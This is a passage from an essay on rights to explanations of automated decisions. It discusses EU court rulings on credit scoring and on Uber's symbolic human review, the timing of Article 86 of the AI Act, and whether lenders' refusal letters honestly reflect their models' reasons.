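Firms can still ask to keep trade secrets from the customer. They must then show the protected information to a court or data protection authority, which decides in each case how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which isn't binding, describes the ruling a little more broadly than the judgment does. It says people must be able to understand which of their data were used and how.

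In CK's case the operator refused her, but the vendor had to explain. A 2023 ruling made this possible. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about* explains that the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to deal with someone. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that knows how the score was made.

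### Human reviewers at Uber and Ola

Companies have a reason to claim that a person made the decision, because the GDPR's strictest rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by automated means. That limit was at issue in Amsterdam after drivers asked the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola how their systems had treated them. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. Ola's drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and how the company assigned journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

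On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers in three linked judgments. The lower court had accepted Uber's argument that its staff reviewed the fraud decisions. The appeals court found that these reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a group of London barristers. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated. According to a WageIndicator summary, there were no examples of Uber's risk team contacting a driver after a temporary block and then using that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

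A reviewer who approves whatever the system proposes is like the judge in the contract case who signs without reading. Courts seldom look at what a judge did to reach a decision, but the Amsterdam court looked at what Uber's reviewers had done and did not treat their involvement as proof that they had thought about the decision.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of four drivers, but that there was not enough evidence that it had wronged the fourth. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) says the court rejected trade secrecy as a ground for withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. In a follow-up ruling that October, a court found that Uber had failed to comply.

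The result could be different if a company's reviewers have the authority and knowledge to overrule the system, and use both in their reviews. The decisions would then not be solely automated, so the GDPR's special right to an explanation might not apply, even if the system's output heavily influenced the reviewers.

### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects them. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human reviewer is involved. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, notes that AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right could therefore apply to a loan refusal.

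Its starting date is less clear. Most of the Act, including Article 86, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, and those for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendments do not mention Article 86. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists 11 changes, none to that article. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

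But the postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk. A lender could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system in the legal sense, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could answer that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to delay her right. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns companies against assuming that every deadline has moved.

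Under the amended Act, a system already in use before the Act's high-risk rules take effect is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private lender that keeps its old model unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR would still apply to the lender's solely automated decisions.

### How letter writers differ from law clerks

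A clerk works for a judge who is supposed to have no stake in who wins, but the person who writes a refusal letter works for one side of a possible dispute. This makes her more like the lawyers who draft findings for a judge after winning. If a model counts an applicant's district against the applicant, an honest letter could lead to a discrimination claim, and a letter that cites "credit history" is less likely to.

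Lenders also have reasons to be accurate. Giving a false reason violates Regulation B, and giving a useful one may bring the applicant back as a customer. Dun & Bradstreet and Uber both cited trade secrets when people asked for explanations, but they were already facing legal claims, so their behaviour is weak evidence about staff who send thousands of routine letters. An employee who fills in a template may have no opportunity to slant it. If the letter favours the lender, the cause is more likely to be an earlier choice, such as how the codes were worded or which comparison selects them.

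Clerks usually have better access to the decider too. The letter writer can't question the model the way a clerk can question a judge, and she may not be able to rerun it. Her technical colleagues might be able to, unless the vendor keeps the model and lets the lender see only scores and codes.

Outsiders, however, can question a company more easily than they can question a court. A refused applicant can phone the lender, complain to a regulator or sue, and in a lawsuit the lender's employees may have to testify. The rule that stops an agency's lawyers from supplying new reasons doesn't cover private lenders, but Regulation B has a partly similar effect. If the lender's lawyers later think of a reason that the model never scored, they can't use it to defend the original refusal letter.

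The answers may still disappoint the applicant, because the employee can describe the codes but the lender refers questions about them to the vendor. Responsibility can also be divided. If another company sends the applicant an inaccurate notice, the CFPB's commentary protects the lender from liability for that company's mistakes, provided the lender supplied accurate information on time and had reasonable procedures to prevent errors.

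### Answering for a decision without describing the model

A lender might reply that it can answer for a refusal without describing how its model works. A judge gives reasons that the losing party can examine and challenge, and nobody expects her to explain what happened in her brain. A lender can likewise tell an applicant that it refuses people whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of their income because too many of them default. The applicant can then show that the lender has her income wrong, or argue that the limit is unreasonable. A description of the model's calculations would not help her do either.

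American and EU law both accept much of this reply. American lenders don't have to explain how a factor lowered a score, and the Court of Justice rejected a formula alone as an explanation. The reply also fits Kahn and Brennan-Marquez's view that authorship of an opinion is a matter of accountability. The lender chose the model, profits from it and can change it, so the lender should answer for the result.

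A lender can be fully accountable for a model's decision and still give the wrong reason for it. For example, it could sincerely defend its debt limit as the reason for refusing ten heavily indebted applicants, when the model had refused everyone in their district, whatever their debts. Accountability obliges the lender to correct its mistake, but it must discover the mistake first. It therefore needs to test the stated reason on the model, even if it never describes the model to the applicants.

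If the test fails, the lender can have an employee decide the application again. She would need the authority to approve it and enough time to study it, which would make the process slower and more expensive. If she then refused the loan because of the applicant's debts, the letter could truthfully give debt as the reason for her decision. If she only confirmed the model's decision, her review would be the kind that the Amsterdam court called symbolic.
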